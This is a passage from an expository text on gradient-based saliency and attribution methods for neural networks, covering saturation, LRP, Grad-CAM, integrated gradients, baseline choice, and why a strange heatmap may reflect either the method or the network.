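The output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. After that the ReLU is off and the output stays at 1. This flattening is called saturation. At x = 2, the derivative is 0, so a gradient map would leave x dark, although x is the only input and has raised the output from 0 to 1. Occlusion with a baseline of 0 would correctly give x a contribution of 1.

Occlusion doesn't always help, however. Shrikumar and colleagues use a version with two inputs, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where both inputs equal 1. The derivatives are zero because the ReLU is off. Occlusion also gives a blank map, because removing either input alone doesn't change the output.

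In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) tested whether saturation occurs in real networks, using a 22-layer ImageNet classifier and thirty random photographs. They scaled each photograph's pixel values from zero (a black image) up to their full values and recorded the probability of the top class. The probability levelled off for all thirty photographs, for most of them at about 20 per cent of full intensity. The class scores, which are computed before the softmax, levelled off too, so the softmax's limit of 1 on probabilities cannot be the only cause.

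Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.994. Most of the pixels with large derivatives lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out parts of those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.997. They concluded that the network didn't need the highlighted pixels and that the gradient was a poor measure of importance for this image. This is good evidence against reading the map as a picture of what supported the label. The derivatives could still be correct, because they describe the effect of very small changes and blacking out an area is a far larger one.

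Displaying such maps as heatmaps makes them more misleading, because a heatmap shows only the relative sizes of the derivatives. In the camera example, the derivatives at full intensity were nearly zero on average, but rescaling makes the largest of them look as bright as a large derivative would. At lower intensities, where the probability was still rising, the largest derivatives did lie on the camera. Integrated gradients, a later method, uses this by adding up the derivatives along a path from a baseline to the image.

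To explain saturation, Sundararajan and colleagues also suggest that the derivatives of important features may flatten out only after the network has learned those features well. If so, good training could make a gradient map less informative about the features that matter most.

### Finding objects without box labels

Despite these problems, the maps often contain enough information to locate an object. Simonyan and colleagues tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Entrants could make five guesses per image, each with a class and a box. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, a guess was correct if the class was right and the area its box shared with a true box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

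The network had learned only from class labels and had never received a box, so Simonyan and colleagues had to turn each map into one:

1. They took the pixels in the top 5 per cent of the map as samples of the object and those in the bottom 30 per cent as samples of the background.
2. They fitted a model of the colours in each sample.
3. GraphCut, a segmentation algorithm, used these colour models to divide the whole image into object and background.
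4. They kept the largest connected object region and drew a box around it.

They repeated this for each of the network's five most probable classes.

| Entry | Trained with box labels? | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Winner, 2013 | Yes | 29.9% |
| Gradient maps with GraphCut, 2013 | No | 46.4% |
| The same group's entry, 2012 | Yes | 50.0% |

The network had never been trained to locate anything, yet it beat the group's own supervised system from the year before. Some of the improvement probably came from better classification, since a wrong class counts as a localisation error. The older system used hand-designed features and had a classification error of 27.0 per cent, against 15.2 per cent for the group's 2013 entry.

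The 46.4 per cent also depends on GraphCut, which Simonyan and colleagues added because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. If the bright pixels cover a dog's face, GraphCut can extend the region to the rest of the dog's similarly coloured body. We can't tell from the contest entry how much of the success came from the derivatives and how much from the colours.

*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) compared gradient maps with a fixed rectangle in the centre of the picture, covering half its area. The test supplied the correct class, so only the box could be wrong. Gradient maps had an error of 41.7 per cent, and the rectangle, which used no network, had an error of 46.3 per cent. The rectangle came this close because ImageNet photographs often have one large object in the middle. The maps added some information about location,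 but their advantage was less than five points.

Later methods designed for localisation did better. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced class activation maps, which had an error of 42.9 per cent on the contest's test set, or 37.1 per cent with a more elaborate way of choosing boxes. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) found no major improvement over class activation maps in the five most recent methods. It also found that researchers had used location labels to tune systems that were supposed to work without them.

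A perfect localisation score wouldn't establish that a map is faithful. If a network recognises huskies by the snow, a faithful map would highlight the snow instead of the dog and fail the test.

### What would change the decision, and what supports it

Samek and colleagues' objection that derivatives show what would change a decision, not what supports it, can also be stated mathematically. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) score each input by its squared derivative. These scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the function is, rather than to the output. In the two-input network above, the squared derivatives sum to 5 at (1, 2) and to 65 at (2.5, 2), while the class scores are 4 and 9.5.

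*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) illustrates the objection with a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A sensitivity map may highlight the flowers, since changing those pixels to show more of the bird would raise the score for "rooster". Someone who reads the map as evidence would wrongly conclude that the network recognises roosters by yellow flowers. However, the example slightly overstates what the derivatives measure, because showing more of the bird means changing many pixels a lot, and each derivative covers only a slight change to one pixel value.

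Shrikumar and colleagues attribute the weakness to the lack of a baseline. They argue that without one, a gradient describes the output's behavior only at the current input, not over a wider range. This is a serious flaw if the goal is to divide up the credit for a prediction.

Sometimes, however, people do want to know what would change the decision. A chemist who hopes to make one of the compounds studied by Baehrens and colleagues less harmful needs this information. Someone checking a classifier's reliability may also want to know whether slight changes in the background would move the score, even if the background contributes little to it now. For these purposes, the zero in the saturation example is the right answer, because a slight change at x = 2 has no effect.

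But the map of Simonyan and colleagues is poorly suited to this use because taking absolute values removes the direction of the change. The signed derivatives give the direction, but only for small steps. At (2.5, 2) in the worked network, the derivative with respect to x₂ is −4, so raising x₂ lowers the score. The score falls from 9.5 to 7.5 as x₂ goes from 2 to 2.5, but then the difference unit switches off and the score rises. Anyone who wants to lower it further has to compute a new gradient.

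## How did later methods try to repair the gradient map?

A gradient map shows only how the class score responds to very small changes in the pixels, and the derivative can be zero for a pixel that matters a great deal. Later methods still work backwards from a class score, but they change the derivatives along the way or combine them with other information. Most aim to measure how much each part of the image contributes to the score instead of how sensitive the score is to changes in that part.

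### Three backward rules for a ReLU

The deconvnet, which Zeiler and Fergus used to show what a feature map responds to, sends a signal backwards from a chosen unit to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this works like backpropagation everywhere except at the ReLUs. A year later, *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) combined the two rules in a method called guided backpropagation. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets the three rules side by side:

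- The plain gradient passes the signal on if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass.
- The deconvnet passes it on if the signal itself is positive.
- Guided backpropagation passes it on only if both are positive.

| Forward input | Backward signal | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
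| −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The deconvnet's rule doesn't use the forward pass. In the two-input network from the previous section, S = 5 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), the signals that reach the two ReLUs from the output are 5 and 1. Both are positive, so the deconvnet passes both back and gives (7, −4) for every input, including (1, 2), where the first ReLU is off and the gradient is (2, 1).

In the networks that Zeiler and Fergus studied, the deconvnet gets information about the image from max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small block of a feature map. The deconvnet records the position of each of these values (the "switches") and sends the signal back to the same place. *Striving for Simplicity* reports that the deconvnet failed completely without switches, while guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without them and produced cleaner pictures than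 the deconvnet.

Both modified rules discard negative signals, however, so they can miss evidence against a class. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a small network that we can call P:

P = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).

At (3, 1) the output is 1, and without x₂ it would be 2. The gradient for x₂ is −1, which correctly shows that x₂ lowers the output. But the signal passed back to ReLU(x₂) is never positive, so the deconvnet and guided backpropagation give x₂ a zero at every input. Samek and colleagues add that the deconvnet doesn't rescale its signal from layer to layer, so a few large values can dominate the map. Sarpong and Commey consider later tests on networks with random weights to be among the strongest criticisms of guided backpropagation.

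### Multiplying the gradient by the input

The simplest way to get from sensitivity to contribution is to multiply each pixel value by its derivative. The first-order Taylor expansion shows why this is reasonable. If we set input i to zero, the output becomes approximately

f(x) − xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ,

so the drop in the output is approximately xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. That drop is also the occlusion score of a single input with a zero fill. Gradient times input is therefore a first-order estimate of occlusion that needs only one backward pass.

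For the two-input network, the estimates and the true drops are:

| | x₁ at (1, 2) | x₂ at (1, 2) | x₁ at (2.5, 2) | x₂ at (2.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 | 17.5 | −8 |
| Occlusion with zero | 2 | −3 | 7.5 | −8 |

The estimate is exact when setting the input to zero doesn't switch any ReLU on or off. In the other two cases, the difference unit switches, and the estimate either has the wrong sign or is more than twice as large as it should be. Saturation also remains a problem, because the product is zero whenever the derivative is zero.

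At both points the two estimates add up to the class score, which is 4 at (1, 2) and 9.5 at (2.5, 2). This holds for any network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs, with no constant terms. Sarpong and Commey write that it happens only when the model is linear, but this network isn't linear.

Researchers apply the same estimate to a language model's internal activations, which are the outputs of its components. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, replace one component's activation with its activation on a contrasting prompt, and record how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching instead estimates this change by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the derivative of the output with respect to the component's activation. As *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) explains,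 a single backward pass gives estimates for all the components, but the errors can be large because the replacement isn't a small change. In GPT-2, an early language model, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the estimated and actual effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots (r = 0.089). *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a more accurate variant based on integrated gradients, a method described below.

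### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the class score itself. It treats the score as a quantity of "relevance" and hands it back through the network, with each unit dividing its relevance among its inputs. Under the conservation rule, the total stays the same at every step:

sum over the pixels = sum over any layer = class score.

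The basic version divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input added to the unit's sum. In the two-input network at (2.5, 2), the sum unit supplies 7 of the 9.5 points and the difference unit supplies 2.5. The sum unit received 5 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, so its 7 points split into 5 and 2. The difference unit received 2.5 and −2, which add up to 0.5, so its 2.5 points split into 12.5 and −10. In total, x₁ gets 17.5 and x₂ gets −8.

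Gradient times input gives the same scores, which Sarpong and Commey list as a known equivalence for ReLU networks without constant terms. In the difference unit, when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, a small amount of relevance turns into two large amounts with opposite signs. Other versions of LRP reduce this problem, for example by adding a small number to the denominator. Conservation fixes only the total relevance, so it doesn't determine the right way to divide it. For language models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes relevance patching, which is attribution patching with LRP's kind of backward pass.

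### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, usually stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. Let A_k(i, j) be the value of feature map k at position (i, j), and let S be the class score. The method first gives every feature map a weight, then adds up the weighted maps:

w_k = average of ∂S/∂A_k(i, j) over all positions

map(i, j) = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j))

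Suppose a filter that detects fur has a weight of 2 for "husky" and one that detects snow has a weight of −1. A position where they output 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. A position where they output 0 and 4 gets −4, which the ReLU turns into 0.

The result is coarse. In many networks, the last convolutional layer has only 7 × 7 positions for a 224 × 224 image, so each value stands for a block of 32 × 32 pixels. Software usually enlarges and smooths the grid before display, but this adds no detail.

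Coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's can still show where objects are. In the 2021 paper *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues measured how well several kinds of map matched objects that people had marked, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On three ImageNet networks, Grad-CAM scored between 0.755 and 0.776, while plain gradients scored between 0.614 and 0.650. On a second set of photographs, Open Images, Grad-CAM scored 0.474, slightly worse than chance.

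### Two axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues found no experiment that could separate a method's errors from the network's, so they proposed two axioms that any attribution method should satisfy.

The first axiom, sensitivity, requires that if an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom on the saturated function from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where it gives x a score of zero at x = 2.

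The second axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks get the same attributions if they give the same output for every possible input, however differently they compute it. Training could end with either network, depending on its random starting point, so a difference between their maps would not reflect any difference in how the output depends on the image. The gradient satisfies this axiom because it depends only on the function the network computes.

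LRP violates it. Compare P with a second network:

Q = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

P and Q always have the same output, which is 1 at (3, 1). In P, the outer ReLU receives 3 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and a constant of −1. If LRP divides the output between the two inputs in the ratio 3 to −1, x₁ gets 1.5 and x₂ gets −0.5. In Q, the constant has already reduced x₁'s part to 2, so the inputs get 2 and −1. If the constant got its own share, the inputs would score 3 and −1 in both networks, but their scores would no longer add up to the output.

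DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's activation with its value at a baseline. It fails on the same pair. Sundararajan and colleagues explain that both methods replace derivatives with finite differences, for which the chain rule doesn't hold in general. The inequality they print to show this is an equality, because the intermediate term cancels. But the rule can fail when several intermediate values combine, and the example with P and Q establishes their point.

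### Adding up gradients along a line

Integrated gradients satisfies both axioms. It starts at a baseline image x′, moves in a straight line to the actual image x, and collects the derivatives on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. With a black baseline, the images along the line are darker copies of the original. The integral is the average derivative of F with respect to pixel i along the line, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value from the baseline to the image.

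For f at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average derivative is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, where the gradient gave it 0. The method also gives each input a score of ½ in the two-input version, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), where the gradient and occlusion each gave both inputs 0.

Unlike occlusion, integrated gradients satisfies completeness:

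Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness holds because each small step along the line changes the output by the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's derivative times the distance it moves. Adding up the steps gives the whole change. Completeness also guarantees the sensitivity axiom, because a pixel that equals its baseline value gets zero. If only one pixel differs from the baseline, it must therefore receive the entire change.

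In practice, a program adds up the derivatives at a finite number of points. For f at x = 2, five evenly spaced points give 0.8 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the total and adding points if it is not close enough. The method reduces to gradient times input when the baseline is zero and the only point used is the image itself.

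They also used the method to find a fault in a network that predicted the activity of molecules. Several atoms in the same molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers examined the architecture and found that it didn't fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so atoms of the same type with the same numbers of each kind of bond always contributed equally. The strange attributions were correct, but the researchers had to inspect the network to establish that.

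### Two correct totals, two answers

Two methods can attribute the same correct total but divide it differently between the inputs. For example, min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, x₁ is the smaller input, so the gradient is (1, 0) and integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁. The Shapley value gives each input ½, as it did when both inputs were 1.

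| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between (1, 0) and (½, ½) somewhat subjective. A slight change in x₂ has no effect, which makes x₁ the critical input and supports (1, 0). But the output would be 0 without x₂, which supports (½, ½). Integrated gradients can therefore assign zero to an input even when removing it would change the output. The sensitivity axiom doesn't rule this out, because it covers only cases where a single feature differs from the baseline.

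The same function also makes integrated gradients jump. The attributions are (1, 0) at the input (1, 1.01) and (0, 0.99) at (1, 0.99), although the output hardly changes. So averaging derivatives along a line doesn't always remove the jumps that ReLUs cause in a gradient map.

### Is integrated gradients the only possible choice?

Path methods add up derivatives along a path from the baseline to the image, and integrated gradients uses a straight path. Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only path methods satisfy four axioms: implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and "dummy". Linearity means that adding two networks together adds their attributions, and dummy means that an input with no effect on the output gets a score of zero. They then argued that, among path methods, only the one using a straight path always gives equal scores to inputs that play the same role and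 have the same values.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the first claim is false as stated. The theorem behind it comes from economics, where the function is the cost of meeting several people's demands. Higher demand never lowers the cost, and nobody pays a negative share. But a class score can fall when a pixel gets brighter, so the theorem doesn't apply to networks.

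Their counterexample uses a path that doubles back. A simple case is the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a path that goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), returns to (0, 0), and then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1). This path gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2. The total is still 1, and the method satisfies all four axioms, but x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the product. Paths that move each input steadily towards its final value can't produce this result, and neither can averages of such paths. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the claim holds if paths that double back also count.

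They restored the original claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no input may get a negative score if the output never falls as the inputs move from their baseline values to their actual ones. They also cite Lerma and Lucas (2021), who found other single paths that satisfy all the original axioms, including the one about inputs with the same role. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) later gave four sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients. Someone who accepts one of these sets has a good argument for the method, but no set of axioms can show that a particular map answers its user's question, and the user still has to choose a baseline.

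### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output itself. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal. An imperceptible change to a picture of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero, but attributions made with that baseline could reflect the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both qualify, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that black may give cleaner edges.

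However, a black baseline hides the importance of black pixels, as a black patch does in occlusion. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients. For a black pixel the distance is 0, so its score is 0 whatever the gradients are. To use Lundstrom and colleagues' example, even if a network recognises a blackbird by its black feathers, those pixels score 0. Suppose the output is 1 − x for a single pixel whose value x is 0 for black and 1 for white. If the pixel is black, a black baseline gives it a score of 0, while a white one gives (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1. But with a white baseline, white pixels always score 0. A dark area on the map may therefore come from the choice of baseline rather than from the network.

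Some methods average the maps from several baselines, but which baselines work best depends on the task. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that replacing a black baseline with the average over two random ones raised agreement with the marked objects from 0.655 to 0.689 on ImageNet, but lowered agreement with the marked areas on retinal scans from 0.833 to 0.791. Expected gradients, a method from Erion and colleagues, averages over baselines drawn from the training images. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) gives some baselines more weight than others, and *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) reduces the computation by drawing its baselines from the line between one baseline and the image.

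A baseline can also be chosen to make a more specific comparison. To explain why a network finds a tumour on a microscope slide, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline. The map then shows what distinguishes the slide from healthy tissue, which is probably closer to what a pathologist wants to know than how it differs from a blank image.

### Changing the path

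Maps from integrated gradients often contain scattered bright pixels away from the object. In the comparison by Kapishnikov and colleagues, the method scored 0.557 on Open Images, while an edge detector that doesn't use the network scored 0.606. The test shows that the bright pixels matched the marked objects poorly, though it doesn't measure the maps' faithfulness to the network.

Kapishnikov and colleagues traced part of the problem to the straight-line path, which brightens all the pixels together and can pass through images where irrelevant pixels have large derivatives. Their method, guided integrated gradients, chooses the path as it goes. At each step, it moves only the 10 per cent of pixels with the smallest absolute derivatives among those that haven't yet reached their final values. Sarpong and Commey mistakenly describe the method as moving the pixels with the largest derivatives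 first. The scores still add up correctly, because completeness holds for any path.

The guided path raised agreement from 0.655 to 0.712 on the ImageNet network but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.619 on the retinal scans. Forcing the path to rejoin the straight line at 20 points raised agreement on the scans to 0.863. By avoiding large derivatives, the guided path can also discard useful information along with the noise, as Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) point out in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*.

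Newer methods keep changing the path. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, use a standard matrix decomposition to split the difference between image and baseline into components, then add the largest first, so broad shapes tend to appear before fine texture. On one ImageNet network, the method scored 0.342 in a test that adds and removes highlighted pixels, compared with 0.251 for the guided path and 0.159 for the straight one. It takes only about 16 per cent longer than ordinary integrated gradients. They acknowledge that the mathematical argument for their path doesn't guarantee a faithful map, and the method still needs a baseline.

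Myana and colleagues keep the straight line but, at every step, divide the change in the output among the pixels using a softmax of the squared derivatives divided by a constant τ, the temperature. On average, their maps were about 47 times as stable under small changes to the image as those of the next-best method. In ImageNet fidelity tests, which add or remove pixels in order of importance, their average lead was only 0.44 per cent.

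This rule also gives credit to inputs that the network ignores, because a softmax never returns exactly zero. Suppose the output equals x₁, which rises from 0 to 1, and a second input x₂ has no effect. At the recommended temperature, τ = 3, x₁ gets 0.58 and x₂ gets 0.42, so the method violates the dummy axiom, which integrated gradients satisfies. Raising the temperature reduces the noise further but also brings the scores of all pixels closer together, whether or not the network uses those pixels.

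## When a heatmap looks wrong, is the method or the network at fault?

Different attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Both explanations describe the same network, so the network alone cannot account for the disagreement. But someone with only one strange-looking map doesn't know whether the method or the network is at fault.

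### Four explanations for a strange map

A heatmap depends on the image, the network and the attribution method. The viewer compares it with an expectation of what the network ought to use, but cannot observe what the network does use. A mismatch therefore has at least four possible explanations:

- The method put the importance in the wrong place.
- The network learned something poor, such as a shortcut, and the map shows this correctly.
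- The method ran the network on off-distribution inputs, such as photographs with grey squares, and the map reflects the network's response to those.
- The viewer was wrong about what a good network would use.

Samek and colleagues illustrate the mistaken expectation with a handwritten 3. The strokes missing on its left distinguish it from an 8, so a map that highlights that blank area is useful, even though it may look wrong because there is no ink there. A map that covers the whole digit evenly looks tidier but is less useful, because it doesn't show what separates the 3 from an 8 or a 9.

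Ordinary photographs can also be off-distribution. Samek and colleagues took a classifier trained on MIT Places, a collection of scenes, and made gradient maps for test images from that collection and from another, SUN397. They judged the maps by how far the class score fell when they scrambled the regions ranked highest. On MIT Places, the gradient maps at first did clearly better than a random ranking, but on SUN397 they did worse than random, even though the classifier and the method were the same. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the SUN397 images being outside the training data, where training has done little to shape the derivatives.

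### Two networks, one map

A small example shows why looking harder at the map doesn't help. Suppose a photograph has two regions, a dog with the value a and snow with the value b, and two networks compute the score for "husky" as follows:

Sound network: S = 1 − ReLU(1 − a) + 0.1b

Shortcut network: S = 1 − ReLU(1 − b) + 0.1b

The sound network relies mainly on the dog, and the shortcut network ignores it. At a = b = 2, they give these results:

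| | Sound network | Shortcut network |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Derivative for the dog | 0 | 0 |
| Derivative for the snow | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Drop in score if the dog is set to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drop in score if the snow is set to 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Both networks produce the same gradient map, with a dark dog and bright snow. The map correctly suggests where the shortcut network's score comes from, but it is misleading for the sound network because the dog's effect has saturated. The derivatives are correct in both cases, and the error comes from reading them as contributions to the score. A reader can't tell from the map and the score which network produced them, and so can't tell whether the method or the network is at fault.

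Occlusion would distinguish these two networks, but it can also miss features that a network uses. Suppose a sound network computes max(face, body) + 0.2 × snow, with all three values equal to 1. Hiding only the face or only the body doesn't change the output, so the snow is the only bright region on the occlusion map.

The opposite error is harder to notice, because the map looks fine. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out that gradient-based methods naturally emphasise edges, which also stand out to people. They write that methods of this kind "provided the answer we wanted to hear", whether or not it was true. In the photograph of the husky, the dog has a sharp outline and the snow is smooth, so a method that mostly traces edges will highlight the dog whichever region the network uses.

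| The network relies on | The method | The map highlights | The viewer concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | is faithful | Dog | Sound network (correct) |
| Dog | misplaces importance | Snow | Shortcut (wrong) |
| Snow | is faithful | Snow | Shortcut (correct) |
| Snow | favours edges | Dog | Sound network (wrong) |

Each map appears in two rows, once with a correct conclusion and once with a wrong one, so it would help to know how often each row occurs. Suppose that 10 out of 100 networks rely on the snow and that the method highlights the wrong region 20 per cent of the time. It then highlights snow for 8 of the 10 networks that rely on it and 18 of the 90 that don't, so only 31 per cent of the maps that highlight snow are correct. If the method errs 2 per cent of the time, the figure is 84 per cent. But estimating a method's error rate requires networks whose reasoning is already known.

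### Early statements of the problem

Samek and colleagues warned in 2015 that the quality of a heatmap depends on the classifier as well as on the method. A random classifier gives random heatmaps. If the training data contain no 3s, the classifier cannot learn that missing strokes distinguish a 3 from an 8, and no method can produce a heatmap showing that it has. They add that a heatmap shows what the classifier relies on, which need not match human intuition or lie on the object.

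They also tried to make use of this dependence. As they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the measured quality of its heatmaps rose along with its accuracy. They suggested that heatmaps could help to judge a network without labelled test images, but left a proper study to later work. This would work only if the method's own errors stayed about the same as the network improved, which a correlation between heatmap quality and accuracy cannot show.

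Sundararajan and colleagues encountered the problem two years later when they looked for a way to test attribution methods. If they changed the highlighted pixels and the score fell, the cause might just be that the altered image was unlike anything in the training data. They could also measure how much of the attribution lay inside a box that people had drawn around the object, but the surroundings can affect the score too. Their own integrated gradients map for a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the leaf.

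"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that no empirical test the researchers could think of could distinguish between artefacts of altering the data, a misbehaving network and a misbehaving method. Their failure to find such a test does not prove that none exists. The axioms they turned to instead can rule out some methods, but a method that satisfies them can still mislead, as integrated gradients did with min(x₁, x₂).

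### Scoring a map by whether it hits the object

Despite these objections, many researchers grade maps by comparing them with objects that people have marked. A popular version is the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. The test names a class that is present in the image, such as "dog", and takes the brightest point of the map for that class. A point on any marked dog, or within 15 pixels of one, is a hit, and any other point is a miss. The accuracy for a class is

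hits / (hits + misses),

and the final score is the average over all classes.

The pointing game is easy when one large object fills the picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report results for difficult images, in which the named class covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present. They include a baseline that always points at the centre.

Their own method, excitation backprop, sends a signal back from the class score and divides it among the units of each layer, following only positive weights. A contrastive version subtracts the map for "not this class". Zhang and colleagues also tested the maps on ImageNet by drawing a box around the bright pixels and checking whether it overlapped enough with the true box. These are the results for one network architecture, GoogleNet, with the pointing game played on a set of photographs called VOC07:

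| Map | Pointing game, all images | Pointing game, difficult images | Box error, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5% | 42.6% | – |
| Gradient | 79.3% | 61.4% | 41.6% |
| Excitation backprop | 79.3% | 60.4% | 38.7% |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1% | 72.3% | 57.0% |

The contrastive maps did best at pointing but had the highest box error of the three methods. Zhang and colleagues explain that these maps usually mark only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough to score a hit but not to draw a box around the whole object. The two tests therefore favor different kinds of map, and neither measures faithfulness.

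Human labels are the right standard for finding objects. Zhang and colleagues wanted to compare how precisely the maps pick out a named object, and they deliberately left the network's classification accuracy out of the score. The score becomes a problem when researchers use it as evidence that a map is faithful, because this assumes that the network relies on the object.

Two examples from Zhang and colleagues show why this assumption matters. Their map for "sink" peaked on the faucet, and a similar confusion arose between skis and ski poles. They list these as typical failures and explain that the objects often appear together. But if the network had learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the map was faithful even though the pointing game counted it as an error. Elsewhere in the paper, the map for "father" concentrates on a child, which they treat as a clue to what the classifier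 has learned. In each case, the map could reflect either a failure of the method or something the network learned, and the map alone can't show which.

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) make the general objection that such scores confound the correctness of the explanation with the correctness of the model. A network that is supposed to detect baseball bats might instead rely on the presence of a hitter and a glove. High test accuracy doesn't rule this out, and the score is least reliable for the networks whose flaws saliency maps are supposed to expose.

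Comparing several methods on a single network doesn't settle whether the method or the network is at fault. If the network classifies a photo of a dog by the snow in the background, a faithful method highlights the snow, while a method that only traces edges may highlight the dog. The less faithful method then scores higher when heatmaps are judged by whether they highlight the dog.

### Two identical classifiers with different maps

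The networks in the examples so far make their decisions differently, but gradient maps can also differ between networks that give the same probabilities for every possible image. As Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out, adding the same function g(x) to every class score Sᵢ doesn't change the softmax probabilities, but it adds the gradient of g to the gradient of every score.

We can choose g to produce any gradient we like. Let t be the gradient that we want class i to have at an image x₀, and set

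g(x) = (t − ∇Sᵢ(x₀)) · x,

where ∇ stands for the gradient. At x₀, the new gradient for class i is ∇Sᵢ(x₀) + t − ∇Sᵢ(x₀) = t. So one of two identical classifiers could have a map that highlights the dog, while the other has a map that highlights the snow. Training does little to prevent this, because the usual training error is computed from the probabilities and is therefore the same for both. Implementation invariance, one of the axioms in the previous section, doesn't help either if we apply it to the scores, because the two networks compute different scores.

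Differences between scores escape this argument. In S_husky − S_shih-tzu, the added function cancels, so a gradient map of the difference depends only on things that affect the choice between the two breeds. The gradient of the training error for class i escapes it too:

−∇Sᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ∇Sⱼ = Σⱼ pⱼ(∇Sⱼ − ∇Sᵢ),

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. The two sides are equal because the probabilities add up to 1, and the right side contains only differences.

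This gradient is close to zero when the network is confident and correct, so a little noise can dominate the map. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that two networks with almost the same training error can have very different gradients. Their example adds a fine ripple, ε sin(mx), to the error. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the error changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by as much as 10.

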